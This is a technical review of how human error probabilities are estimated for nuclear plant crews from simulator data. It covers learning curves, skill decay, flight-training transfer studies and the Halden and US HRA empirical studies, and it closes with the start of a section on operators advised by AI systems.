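1. **Start and end.** Find the cue that starts the event and the plant condition that counts as failure. Nelson and colleagues give two water levels for starting feed and bleed, 12 percent in two of three steam generators and 50 percent in any two. The plant in this case has four steam generators, so the first criterion probably belongs to a different plant.
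2. **Tasks.** Follow the plant's own procedure and look for missing work, especially outside the control room. For each task, ask whether failing it alone would cause the event. If the task only checks earlier work, treat it as recovery.
3. **Context.** Have a second analyst code the context of the task that contributes most, without seeing the error counts. Compare the codes with the search that actually produced the data.
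4. **Counts.** Get the failures and trials for every task and redo the arithmetic. Mark any value that comes mainly from a prior, and see how far one more failure would move the total.
5. **Definition of failure.** Find out who judged the trials, and whether a failure by their standard would also be a failure in the risk model.
6. **Time.** Measure the available time from the cue, and make sure that the estimate includes the chance of running out exactly once. Try a wider spread of crew response times.
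7. **Recovery.** Separate measured recovery factors from assumed ones. Check that a crew could still reach the recovery step after each error, and that the error counts don't already exclude errors that crews corrected.
8. **Simulator and reality.** Ask whether the analyst adjusted the simulator result for real conditions, as Chang and Franklin advise, including differences in crew composition and stress. None of the three SACADA calculations includes such a step.
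9. **Range.** Recalculate the HEP with at least one other defensible choice of tasks or contexts, and enter both results in the risk model. If the difference would change a decision about the plant, the estimate needs more data or a closer analysis before anyone relies on it.

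## Learning curves, skill loss and transfer of training

Crews get better at a task with practice and worse when they stop practicing. A human error probability (HEP) estimated from training sessions therefore applies only to crews at a similar stage of practice. It will be wrong for crews with much more or much less practice, even if the coders worked carefully.

### How error rates fall with practice

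Performance usually improves quickly at first and then more slowly. One common description is a power law with a floor:

error rate in session *n* = floor + (first-session rate − floor) × *n*⁻ʳ

The floor is the error rate that would remain after unlimited practice, and the exponent *r* controls how fast crews approach it. In an invented example, the first-session error rate is 0.10, the floor is 0.01 and *r* is 0.5. The excess over the floor is 0.09 in the first session, and in each later session it is 0.09 divided by the square root of the session number. In the ninth session the excess is 0.09/3 = 0.03, so the error rate is 0.04.

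If an analyst pools all nine sessions, each with 1,000 opportunities for error, the total is about 513 errors in 9,000 opportunities, or 0.057. That is about 40 percent higher than the crews' current error rate and matches their rate between the third and fourth sessions. The 90 percent Jeffreys interval, 0.053 to 0.061, excludes the current rate because it accounts for sampling variation but not for learning. Pooling only the last three sessions gives 0.042, which is much closer to the current rate.

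Sorting the data by session doesn't fully solve the problem, because a single session can mix tasks at very different stages of practice. For example, a licensed crew has checked indicators thousands of times but may have practiced feed and bleed only a few times.

The main rival to the power law is an exponential curve. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, explain that each round of practice removes a constant share of the remaining possible improvement on an exponential curve, but a shrinking share on a power-law curve. This table continues the invented example with an exponential curve that has the same floor and the same rates in the first and ninth sessions.

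| Session | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| 9 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 25 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| 81 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

With 100 opportunities for error in the fifth session, one curve predicts five errors and the other six, so data from the first nine sessions would probably not show which curve is right. By session 25, one prediction is twice the other. Both curves are good enough for smoothing existing data, but not safe for predicting the error rate of crews with far more practice.

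### Group averages and individual curves

Psychologists long treated the power law as the general law of practice. Evans and colleagues recount that Newell and Rosenbloom compared it with an exponential curve in 15 experiments in 1981, and the power law fitted better in every one. But Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged the results across people first. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted both curves to each person separately in 17 data sets, and the exponential fitted better in most cases.

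Averaging can produce this reversal by itself. Suppose everyone in a group starts with an error rate of 0.10 and has a floor of 0.01. Half of them lose 50 percent of their excess over the floor with each session, and the other half lose 10 percent. The group's average excess falls by 30 percent between the first two sessions, but by only about 10 percent between the ninth and tenth, because the fast learners have almost reached the floor by then. The group's learning seems to slow down, as in a power law, although each person's excess still falls by the same percentage every session.

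The average also doesn't match anyone in the group. In the ninth session it is 0.030, while the fast learners are at 0.010 and the slow ones at 0.049. An analyst who wants to know whether a particular crew is ready needs that crew's own learning curve.

Individual curves can be irregular too. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* covers up to 500 exercises in tasks such as memory and verbal fluency. A single power law fitted the average scores almost perfectly, but dividing each individual's curve into several pieces fitted their scores better.

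Evans and colleagues found that a delayed exponential curve, in which people improve slowly at first, then faster, and then level off, worked best for most kinds of task they examined. One possible cause of this pattern is a change of strategy. For example, people who are asked which letter comes nine places after F have to count through the alphabet at first, but eventually remember that it is O. So crews that show no improvement over their first three sessions with a new control system may still improve with more practice.

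These studies fitted curves to response times and test scores, so it is an assumption that error probabilities follow the same curves. A good fit also doesn't show why people improve. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives power-law curves of the same shape from three different mechanisms, including differences between learners and a long tail of rare situations. The long tail is a concern for risk assessment, which is mostly about rare situations. If crews master the common situations first, their overall error rate can fall smoothly while their error rate in rare situations hardly changes.

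### Skill loss between sessions

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles about skills that people had learned and then not used. They found almost no loss immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by an average of 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92 percent of people fresh from training.

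People lost more skill in cognitive tasks and tasks requiring accuracy than in physical tasks and tasks requiring speed. If the same is true in control rooms, the HEP for diagnosing a fault will rise faster between training sessions than the HEP for turning a switch. An analyst who applied one correction for skill loss to every task would then underestimate the loss in diagnosis.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a much larger meta-analysis, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It covers procedural skills that involve movement, and it treats time without practice as a continuous variable instead of sorting studies into broad bands. Earlier reviews had relatively few studies, and most of those tested people after short gaps, so the figure for losses after more than a year is less certain than the figures for shorter gaps. An analyst can convert a loss in standard deviations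 into an HEP only if they know how test scores relate to errors on the task.

Pilots can recover some of their skill quickly. *Simulator Cockpit Motion and the Transfer of Initial Flight Training* (Jacobs, 1976) describes an experiment by Jefferson Koonce with 90 instrument pilots, some in current practice and some not. Each pilot flew a check of about an hour and a half on each of three days, in a simulator on the first two days and in an aircraft on the third.

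All the groups improved significantly between the first and second checks. Jacobs interprets this as refreshed skill, though some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the simulator. Either way, error counts from the first check would have given a higher estimated error rate than counts from the second, for the same pilots and the same kind of check.

The estimated HEP therefore depends on when analysts count errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a crew's HEP is 0.02 just after a training session and rises steadily to 0.06 by the next one. An accident can happen at any time between sessions, so the right HEP for a risk assessment is the average, 0.04. Counting errors on the crew's first attempt in each session would give 0.06, and counting them at the end would give 0.02. To correct for this, an analyst needs to know when each crew last practiced the task and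 how many times it has attempted it that day.

Automation makes it harder to establish when someone last practised a skill. A pilot may fly every week but leave nearly every approach to the autopilot, so the flight log shows plenty of experience even though the pilot has had little practice at flying an approach by hand. Similarly, an operator with an AI adviser may deal with many faults without diagnosing any unaided.

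If the operator's own skill fades, an HEP estimated before the plant introduced the AI adviser will be too low when the adviser is unavailable. But skill may not fade as fast as the meta-analyses suggest. They cover people who stopped using a skill, while an operator with an adviser still sees the alarms, reads the diagnosis and may learn from it. A plant could measure the skill loss by switching the adviser off in some training sessions and comparing operators who have recently diagnosed faults unaided with those who haven't.

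### Hours saved in the aircraft

Aviation researchers have a direct test of whether simulator practice helps in real flight. They train one group of students partly in a simulator and another only in the aircraft, and compare how many hours each group needs in the air to reach the same standard. The result is the transfer effectiveness ratio (TER):

TER = (aircraft hours without the simulator − aircraft hours with it) / simulator hours

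*Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning* (Payne, 1982) gives an example in which students need 10 hours in the aircraft without simulator training, but only 5 after spending 5 hours in a simulator. The transfer effectiveness ratio (TER) is 1, meaning that each simulator hour saves one aircraft hour. Percent transfer, an older measure, is 50 percent. It would still be 50 percent if the students had needed 20 hours in the simulator, but the TER would then be 0.25.

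Povenmire and Roscoe's *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer* (1972) built on a comparison of two trainers that they ran in 1969 and published in 1971. In that comparison, students spent 11 hours in one of the trainers and did the rest of their training in a light aircraft. The newer device, the Link GAT-1, saved 11 aircraft hours, for a transfer effectiveness ratio (TER) of 1.0. The older AN-T-18 saved 9 hours, for a TER of about 0.8. Neither device reduced the total hours of training, but an hour in a trainer was cheaper than an hour in the air.

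A single ratio for 11 hours doesn't show whether the last hour was as useful as the first. In the 1972 experiment, Povenmire and Roscoe randomly assigned beginners at the University of Illinois to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in the GAT-1. Instructors chose how to use the time, and the students otherwise followed the normal course for a private pilot's certificate. The average hours in this table include only students who passed.

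| Trainer hours | Students who passed | Average aircraft hours | Aircraft hours saved | TER for all trainer hours | TER for the added hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 of 20 | 45.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 13 of 14 | 40.3 | 5.2 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 of 14 | 38.6 | 6.8 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 of 17 | 37.9 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved more than five hours in the air, but the last four of 11 saved only about 40 minutes. With an instructor, an hour in the trainer cost $16 and an hour in the aircraft cost $22, so a trainer hour had to save at least 0.73 aircraft hours to pay for itself. Povenmire and Roscoe put the break-even point between the fourth and fifth hours. Three trainer hours saved about $66 per student, while 11 hours cost about $11 more than they saved.

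The diminishing returns are plausible, but the exact ratios are uncertain. The groups' flight hours differed significantly (*p* = 0.0014). However, the course calendar kept those hours artificially close together, because students needed about 25 hours to cover the material and slow learners often took the test when the semester ended. Povenmire and Roscoe therefore also estimated when each student's scores reached the passing standard. The savings were almost the same, but students varied so much more on this measure that the differences were not significant (*p* = 0.29).

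Leaving out students who failed could also distort the ratios. One student failed in the 3-hour group, compared with seven in the 11-hour group. Chance could explain this difference, but if the trainer changed which students got through the course, the averages would be based on different kinds of students.

A TER also depends on how people use the device. In 1969, 11 hours in the GAT-1 trainer saved 11 hours in the air. In 1972, they saved 7.2 hours, measured by when students reached the standard. The gap may be due to chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe noticed that the trainers were no longer new and often broke down, and that the instructors had lost patience with the machines. *Synthetic Flight Training Revisited* (Williges, Roscoe and Williges, 1972) describes a device for teaching pilots to use the view outside the cockpit. It helped private pilots but not military ones, which was attributed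 at the time to the quality of the instruction.

Decades of such experiments have not produced a standard ratio. Rantanen and Talleur reviewed 19 studies spanning 56 years in *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers* and found it hard to draw clear conclusions about how best to use ground trainers.

### Simulator motion

Airline simulators usually stand on a hexapod, a platform with six moving legs that tilts and shakes the cockpit. The platform is expensive, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Volpe Center, a government transportation research institute, tested whether pilots need it. *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation* (Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman, 2011) summarizes four studies.

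In each study, one group trained in a simulator with full motion, and the other trained without motion or with a substitute for it. Both groups then flew a test in the simulator with full motion, which stood in for the aircraft. Researchers call this design quasi-transfer, whereas a true transfer study tests pilots in a real aircraft. The pilots flew maneuvers in which motion should matter, such as responding to an engine failure just after they were committed to taking off.

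| Pilots | Simulated aircraft | Training compared with full motion | Differences in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional airline captains | Twin turboprop | No motion | Motion group held airspeed better; no-motion group swung less from side to side |
| Experienced 747 pilots | Boeing 747-400 | No motion | No-motion group held heading better on an instrument approach |
| Newly hired pilots | Boeing 717-200 | No motion | Motion group held airspeed better after an engine failure |
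| Pilots with under 500 hours | Twin turboprop | Moving seat | No difference in takeoff performance |

Bürki-Cohen and colleagues consider all these differences too small to matter in operation. In the 747 study, pilots with motion reacted to an engine failure 0.4 seconds sooner than pilots without it in the first test and 0.3 seconds sooner during training. The advantage disappeared once the other group also had motion. Those pilots could use motion cues immediately, even though they had trained without them.

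The moving seat in the fourth study only moves vertically and vibrates. *Transfer of Training from a Full-Flight Simulator* (Sparko, Bürki-Cohen and Go, 2010) analyzed 20 pilots trained with the seat and 20 trained with full motion. With groups of this size, a standard test would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about two-thirds of the time. The study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from full motion but weak evidence against a moderate one.

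In *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator*, Zaal, Schroeder and Chung looked for smaller effects using a NASA simulator that moves about ten times as far as a typical training simulator. Sixty-one general aviation pilots trained with no motion, one of two levels of hexapod motion, or the simulator's full motion, and then all took a test with full motion. The training condition affected some results in every task, including where pilots touched down and how quickly they used the pedals after an engine failure. Some effects were the opposite of those predicted, so the researchers warn against oversimplifying the effects of motion.

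A meta-analysis of 24 studies by De Winter, Dodou and Mulder helps explain the conflicting results. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues report that in this analysis simulator motion had no effect for experienced pilots (−0.01 standard deviations), a large effect on tasks in which pilots respond to a disturbance (0.84), and almost none on ordinary maneuvering (0.07). They object that the meta-analysis combines very different simulators from four decades, so the averages may not describe any particular device.

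Where pilots took the final test made an even bigger difference. The benefit of training with motion was 1.19 standard deviations when researchers tested pilots in a simulator with the same motion used in training, but 0.10 and not statistically significant when they tested them in a real aircraft. A large benefit in a second simulator session may therefore come partly from familiarity with the simulator.

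This is a serious limitation because most recent evidence comes from simulators alone. Neal, Fussell and Hampton (2020), in *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature*, found 26 airplane studies published since 2004, 16 of which used quasi-transfer. Zaal and colleagues knew of no true transfer experiment with a commercial airliner. Such an experiment would be expensive, and simulating engine failures near the ground in a real aircraft is dangerous.

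*Virtual Reality Flight Simulation* (2026) reports a test in which students at an Australian university flew a simple pattern in a flight simulator on an ordinary computer screen. Sixty students took the test before training with a virtual reality headset, and 46 others took it afterwards. On average, the first group stayed within the limits for altitude, heading and bank angle 16 percent of the time and the second group 33 percent, a difference of 0.95 standard deviations.

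The students clearly learned something, but the study had no group that trained on the ordinary screen, so the headset may have added nothing. The study also didn't test the students in an aircraft. Effects in earlier studies of virtual reality ranged from a loss of 1.67 standard deviations to a gain of 1.82, so one program's result is a poor predictor of another's.

### Why a transfer ratio is not an error rate

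A positive TER is good evidence that simulator practice is relevant to the real task. If three hours in a trainer save five in an aircraft, students must be learning something there that they can use in the air. Jacobs cites earlier work in which flight simulators were most effective for teaching procedures and less so for skills that depend on feel. This is encouraging for nuclear control rooms, where most of the work is following procedures, though the evidence comes from flying.

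But a TER doesn't measure how often trained people make errors. Povenmire and Roscoe measured how long students took to pass the same final flight check, and those who passed finished at roughly the same standard in every group. The trainer could have saved five hours whether those students later forgot a checklist item once in 50 flights or once in 5,000.

Measures of flying precision don't give an HEP either. A pilot whose aircraft swings half a degree per second faster than another's after an engine failure has not necessarily made an error. Researchers could set a limit, such as a maximum heading deviation, and count how often pilots exceeded it, but that would give an HEP for the simulator, not for the aircraft.

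Studies that compare the same people in the simulator and in the aircraft provide stronger support for using simulator results. Williges and colleagues cite 1969 work by Trans World Airlines and American Airlines in which simulator evaluations accurately predicted how experienced pilots performed in the aircraft. Jacobs reports that simulator scores in Koonce's experiment also predicted scores in the air well.

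Good prediction in this sense means that pilots who do best in the simulator also tend to do best in the aircraft, but error rates in the two settings can still be very different. If every pilot made exactly twice as many errors in the simulator as in the air, the correlation would be perfect, but the simulator HEP would be twice the operational one.

Koonce found that pilots who had motion in the simulator flew it better than those who didn't. All three groups did better in the aircraft, and the group without motion improved the most. Jacobs could not tell whether they improved because the aircraft was easier to fly or because they had benefited from two days of practice. An analyst who used the unadjusted simulator scores to predict performance in the aircraft would have underestimated all three groups, most of all the pilots without motion.

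To convert a simulator HEP into an operational one, researchers would need to count errors and opportunities for the same task in both settings, with people at the same stage of practice. If crews missed 20 of 1,000 required callouts in the simulator and 30 of 1,000 on ordinary flights, for example, the analyst could multiply the simulator HEP for callouts by 1.5. That factor would apply only to callouts, and researchers could not derive one for feed and bleed this way because plants almost never have to do it.

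## Whether an estimate holds for other crews, simulators and plants

An HEP from simulator sessions comes from particular crews, using a particular simulator, in scenarios chosen for training or research. A risk analyst wants to apply it to other crews, other control rooms and real accidents. Researchers have tested whether that works by asking analysts to predict how crews would perform, and by giving similar tasks to different people on different simulators. Comparisons with real emergencies are much harder.

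### Predictions tested at Halden

The largest test used a full-scope simulator at the Halden Reactor Project, an OECD research program in Norway. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes how 14 licensed crews from one plant each faced four simulated accidents. Thirteen teams of analysts submitted 14 sets of predictions, nearly all using different HRA methods. They based these on descriptions of the scenarios, the procedures and the crews' training. The staff who analyzed the simulator recordings did not see the predictions.

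Two of the accidents were tube ruptures and two were losses of all feedwater. Each type had a straightforward version and one with extra faults, such as failed instruments. Because of simulator problems, the feedwater results cover only ten crews. For some of the tasks, the table shows how many crews failed.

| Task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the ruptured steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
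| Cool the reactor | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Start feed and bleed before the steam generators are dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The contrast was clearest for the relief valve. Seven crews had an indicator that correctly showed the valve as open, and all of them shut it off in time. The other seven had an indicator that wrongly showed it as closed, and none of them did. If the indicator made no difference, chance would produce a split this complete less than once in 1,000. A single HEP for shutting off a leaking relief valve would be badly wrong for both groups, even though they came from the same plant and had the same training.

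Most analysts correctly predicted which tasks would be harder, but many underestimated how hard they would be. For feed and bleed with failed gauges, seven of ten crews failed. Nearly all the predicted HEPs were above 0.1, but many were still below the range that this result supports. Many predictions for the two hardest tube-rupture tasks were also too low. According to the NRC, some analysts ignored the diagnosis the crew had to make, and others described the difficulties correctly but chose an HEP that did not reflect them.

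The predictions for the other tube-rupture tasks fit the data better, but the test was also much easier to pass. For a task with no failures in 14 attempts, the 90 percent interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.13, so predictions of 0.001 and 0.1 both fit despite the hundredfold difference. Small samples can hardly test a prediction for an easy task, though they can reveal a large error in a prediction for a hard one.

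To learn more from the easy tasks, the researchers also ranked all the tasks by difficulty, using near misses and the problems they saw crews overcome. As a group, the predictions followed this ranking for the four hardest tube-rupture tasks but barely distinguished among the rest. Because the ranking is partly a matter of judgment, this comparison tests the analysts' predictions against other experts' opinions as well as the crews' performance.

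The analysts also disagreed with each other. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, left out the highest and lowest prediction for each task and measured the spread of the rest. In the tube ruptures, the highest remaining HEP was typically 30 to 100 times the lowest remaining one. In the feedwater accidents it was about ten times, perhaps because the analysts had by then discussed the tube-rupture results with the researchers. No method's predictions were consistently high or low, so an analyst can't treat any of the methods as a safe upper bound.

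### Feed and bleed with failed gauges

The feedwater scenarios show how much an error estimate depends on the definition of failure. The crews' procedure told them to start feed and bleed when the water level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12 percent. In the harder version, two of the level gauges stuck above 12 percent, so a crew that followed the procedure literally would never start it. Crews were also busy trying to restore feedwater with a pump that was too weak to do so.

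Seven crews started feed and bleed between 4 and 24 minutes after the steam generators had boiled dry. Of the three crews that started in time, only one realized the gauges were wrong. The other two let the reactor's pressure rise, one by starting the emergency injection early and the other by failing to depressurize the steam generators properly. High pressure is a separate reason to start feed and bleed, so these two crews started in time more or less by accident. The count includes all three as successes, but an analyst estimating how often crews spot a failed gauge should count only one.

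The seven late crews all acted before the core would have been damaged, so no crew failed in either version by the standard that matters in a risk assessment. This result is compatible with the HEPs of 0.019 to 0.061 in the worked estimate, but it supports them only weakly, because even with an HEP of 0.061 the chance that all ten crews succeed is more than half. Liao and colleagues warn that several of the study's deadlines were stricter than those in typical risk assessments, so its failure rates are too high to use directly.

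The late crews also provide a rare test of the THERP rule for dependence. Analysts in the study had to estimate the chance that a crew that had missed the first deadline would also miss a second, set at 25 minutes after the steam generators ran dry. All seven late crews met the second deadline, one with only a minute to spare, although most analysts had assumed that one failure makes the next more likely.

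Under high dependence, the chance of a second failure is at least 0.5, and seven successes in a row would happen less than 1 percent of the time. Under moderate dependence, the chance of a second failure is about 0.15, and seven successes in a row would happen about a third of the time. The result is good evidence against high dependence but weak evidence against moderate dependence. The NRC suggests that the crews recovered because the level readings became flat lines once the steam generators were dry, which made the faulty gauges easier to recognize. The THERP rule does not account for such new information after a first failure.

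These results may not hold even for the same crews at their own plant. The plant has conventional panels, whereas the Halden simulator uses computer screens, so the crews needed extra training before the experiment. Each crew also had only three people, without the operator who would normally have looked after the feedwater systems. The NRC reports that the extra work left the others less able to monitor and diagnose the faulty gauges. With full crews, fewer than seven in ten might have failed.

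### Analysts using the same method

The Halden study could not show whether the disagreements came from the methods or from the people using them, because only one method had more than one team. Some specialists also doubted that results from European crews would apply in the United States. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) addressed both problems with an experiment on a US plant's simulator. Nine teams took part, two or three for each of four methods. Unlike the Halden teams, they could visit the plant and interview operators and trainers.

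Only four crews took part, and the study had usable results for four events.

| Event | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Protect the reactor coolant pumps' seals after losing their cooling | 4 of 4 |
| Isolate a ruptured steam generator just after feed and bleed | 3 of 4 |
| Start feed and bleed despite a false reading of feedwater flow | 0 of 4 |
| Isolate a ruptured steam generator in a standard tube rupture | 0 of 3 |

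Again, many analysts set their HEPs too low for the hardest events. But four crews are too few to estimate an HEP precisely. If all four fail, we can be 95 percent confident only that the HEP is above 0.47, and if all four succeed, only that it is below 0.53. We can use the study to rule out a prediction of 0.01 for the first event, but not to tell a good prediction from a bad one for the last two.

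The analysts' HEPs varied most for the standard tube rupture, the easiest event. Although all nine teams gave it their lowest HEP, the highest of those nine values was about 1,000 times the lowest, compared with 10 to 30 times for the other events.

Liao and colleagues trace part of this disagreement to teams using the same method differently. Three teams combined the Cause-Based Decision Tree with a formula for response times. For the standard tube rupture, two of them gave the crew no credit for catching its own errors, although there was plenty of time, and so got higher HEPs than the third. For another event, one of the teams misunderstood what counted as failure. Forester and colleagues also list different impressions from the interviews with trainers as a source of disagreement, so two teams may see a plant differently even after visiting it.

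The least consistent method was SPAR-H, in which the analyst multiplies a base probability by factors for the conditions. The other three were somewhat more consistent, but with only two or three teams per method, the difference could be chance. Agreement between teams also doesn't show that their estimates are accurate. Eight of the nine teams gave similar HEPs for another event, in which the crew has only 13 minutes to start feed and bleed because it failed to shut down the reactor by hand. Those estimates couldn't be checked, because every crew did shut down the reactor by hand and the situation never arose.

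A total HEP can also look reasonable when the analysis attributes the error to the wrong part of the task. Some methods add the probability of failing to diagnose the problem to the probability of failing to carry out the response. For feed and bleed with the false flow reading, one team's HEP came mostly from carrying out the response, although the hard part was noticing that the reading was false. A plant that relied on this analysis might train its crews to operate the valves rather than to question the instruments.

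The US study supported Halden's conclusions about the methods. It doesn't show that European and American crews have the same HEPs, because the two groups faced different scenarios with different time limits.

### Operators and students on simplified simulators

Another way to test an estimate is to change the people and the simulator but keep the type of task. Idaho National Laboratory did this in its Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP), which recruited 36 licensed operators from Korean plants and 36 nuclear engineering students. Each participant worked alone on either Rancor or the more complex Compact Nuclear Simulator.

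Simplified simulators cost less to use than full-scope simulators and are easier to change. In *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers can't easily alter a full-scope simulator's displays to test, for example, whether larger symbols prevent errors, but they can on a simplified one. The program is meant to supplement full-scope data, not replace them.

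The SHEEP researchers coded errors under the HuREX scheme, so their results can be compared with those of the Korean crews on full-scope simulators. The table shows some of the comparisons that Park and colleagues published in 2024. Each HEP is the mean from a Jeffreys update, with errors and opportunities in brackets.

| Primitive task | Rancor: students | Rancor: operators | Compact: students | Compact: operators | Full-scope: crews |
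|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare parameters | 0.0005 (0/1,056) | 0.0005 (0/1,082) | 0.0004 (0/1,216) | 0.0004 (0/1,257) | 0.0002 (1/6,930) |
| Check the state of an indicator | 0.0047 (6/1,370) | 0.0004 (0/1,417) | 0.013 (22/1,754) | 0.0059 (10/1,786) | 0.0020 (19/9,572) |
| Operate a simple control | 0.0019 (2/1,342) | 0.0019 (2/1,323) | 0.0099 (9/963) | 0.0082 (8/1,041) | 0.014 (37/2,762) |
| Control equipment continuously as the plant responds | 0.50 (22/44) | 0.35 (15/43) | 0.046 (5/118) | 0.012 (1/128) | 0.053 (29/556) |
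| Identify the overall state of the plant | – | – | 0.31 (9/30) | 0.016 (0/30) | 0.0076 (1/197) |

Some of the results agree well. Hardly anyone made a mistake in comparing parameters, regardless of training or simulator. For simple controls, the HEP was 0.008 for operators on the Compact simulator and 0.014 for full-scope crews, and the 90 percent intervals overlap.

Continuous control is the clearest case of an estimate failing to carry over between simulators. Operators on Rancor had an HEP of 0.35, nearly seven times that of crews on a full-scope simulator. On the Compact simulator, the HEP was 0.012, less than a quarter of the full-scope value. An analyst therefore can't apply one correction factor to every simplified simulator, because the Rancor estimate needs to be lowered and the Compact estimate raised.

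One possible reason is that the same task name covers different work on different simulators. On Rancor, a participant starting up the reactor had to raise the power while using bypass valves to keep the core below a temperature limit. A full-scope crew can split such work between several people. The Rancor operators also had only 43 opportunities in total, so a few people who struggled could have had a large effect.

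Students can have similar HEPs to operators without being good substitutes for them. On Rancor, each group made two errors with simple controls in over 1,300 opportunities, but both groups' HEPs were about one seventh of the full-scope HEP, so this similarity is not evidence that they would perform alike in a real control room. On the Compact simulator, the two groups also had similar HEPs, but all eight of the operators' errors were omissions, while six of the students' nine were wrong actions. If the groups tended to make the same kinds of error, a difference this large would occur less than 1 percent of the time. Training or software that prevented the students' errors might therefore do little to prevent the operators' errors.

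Students misjudged the overall state of the plant on 9 of 30 occasions, while the operators made no errors in 30. Experience should matter most for this kind of judgment, which is close to what crews must do when an accident doesn't match the procedure.

Simplified simulators may be better at showing what makes errors more likely than at estimating the HEP itself. *A Framework to Integrate Human Reliability Data Obtained from Different Sources* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2022) scored procedures for complexity, based on features such as the number of actions and how complicated the logic is. When the score rose from 4 to 5, the chance of finding an error rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 on the full-scope simulator and from about 0.2 to 0.6 on the simplified Rancor simulator. These figures are the chance of at least one error in a piece of work, not an HEP per opportunity. The agreement between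 simulators is also limited, because the trend for omissions alone differed noticeably between full-scope crews, Rancor operators and students.

### Tasks that a lone participant can't show

Rancor can provide data on only 12 of the 22 primitive tasks in HuREX. Four of the missing ten involve talking to somebody else, so a participant working alone never does them. In three of these, a supervisor directs an operator to gather information, move a control or notify somebody. In the fourth, an operator contacts people outside the control room. Rancor's procedures and displays don't require the other six, which are combining several pieces of information, reading a graph, checking for abnormal values, diagnosing a fault, identifying the plant's overall state and predicting how it will develop.

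The Compact simulator can in principle add four of these: reading graphs, diagnosis, identification and prediction. But the SHEEP results contain no data on prediction. They also list an HEP of zero for reading a value on the Compact simulator, which is not an estimate because nobody had an opportunity to do that task there.

The missing communication tasks matter because they account for much of the risk, and no amount of data from people working alone would reveal it. In the HuREX counts used for the comparison, the four tasks that involve another person made up 14 percent of the opportunities but 84 of the 189 errors (44 percent). Supervisors made 53 errors in 830 opportunities when directing an operator to move a control. Communication was also the largest item in the published step of the Korean feed-and-bleed estimate.

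### From the simulator to a real emergency

Real emergencies are too rare for a direct comparison of error rates, even across many plants. If each plant lost all feedwater once in 1,000 years, as in the invented event tree, a fleet of 400 would have one such loss every two and a half years. Showing that the HEP is below 5 percent would take 60 successful responses in a row, or about 150 years.

Incident reports can reveal errors that simulator scenarios have missed, but they don't include the number of opportunities for error, which is needed to estimate a probability. Aviation researchers can at least follow trainees from the simulator into an aircraft, though usually not into an emergency.

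The evidence on how real conditions differ is therefore indirect. The best documented difference is that crews in a simulator expect a fault. The airline crews that Thomas studied missed far fewer problems in the simulator than crews do on ordinary flights, and the nuclear experiments probably have the same bias. In the US study, the trouble began one or two minutes into every scenario. A crew several hours into a quiet night shift isn't waiting for something to go wrong, as a crew starting a simulator experiment is, and may also be tired.

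Stress is harder to assess. The NRC acknowledges that simulated emergencies may not produce realistic stress. The Halden crews sometimes showed stress, but in the hard feedwater scenario all three crews that succeeded showed it, as did some that failed, so it did not explain the results. Nobody in the simulator feared a real accident, so these sessions can't show what such fear would do. It might, for example, make operators fixate on one explanation and ignore evidence against it.

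Work outside the control room was also simplified. At Halden, one expert sat in a gallery and answered the crew's telephone calls, playing the field operators, the safety engineer and the plant's management. The researchers decided in advance how difficult each outside job would be. This keeps the test fair across crews, but a real field operator might misunderstand the request or be unable to reach the equipment. An HEP that depends on outside work, such as the Korean one for feed and bleed, needs separate evidence for that work.

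Simulators are still worth using despite these problems because they are the only place where researchers can watch many crews respond to the same emergency. Researchers can record successes as well as failures, replay the recordings and ask crew members what they were thinking. They can also change one thing and rerun the accident. The effect of the false valve indicator would be almost impossible to establish from real events, because no two plants would have had the same leak with different indicators.

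Critics can reply that repeating an artificial situation makes an estimate more precise without making it apply to real accidents. This objection is strong against entering a simulator failure rate directly in a risk assessment, and the NRC itself lists realism among the reasons that is difficult. It is weaker against using simulators to find out how crews fail. If trained operators wait for a stuck gauge to reach 12 percent in a simulator, where they expect faults, there is little reason to think they would never do so in a real accident.

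Correcting the HEP itself remains a matter of judgment. The simulator value for noticing that something is wrong is probably too low, because real crews are less prepared. For the steps that follow, it is unclear whether the value should be raised or lowered. Real crews may have more people and more time than the crews at Halden, but they may also be afraid, tired or unable to reach a field operator by phone.

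## How operators err when an AI system advises them

An AI advisory system does part of the diagnosis before the operator looks at the screen. The operator still has to notice the advice, understand it and decide whether to believe it. Good advice can prevent errors that an unaided crew would have made, but only if the operator notices and accepts it.

### What the systems do

Some systems filter or rank alarms, so that a crew facing dozens of them sees the urgent ones first. Others compare the plant's measurements with known faults, identify the most likely one and point to the matching procedure. Ahn, Bae and colleagues (2022) proposed an assistant that checks operators' actions and warns them of errors. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, discuss adding a chat interface to a maintenance tool, so that nuclear plant staff can ask about equipment in plain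 language.

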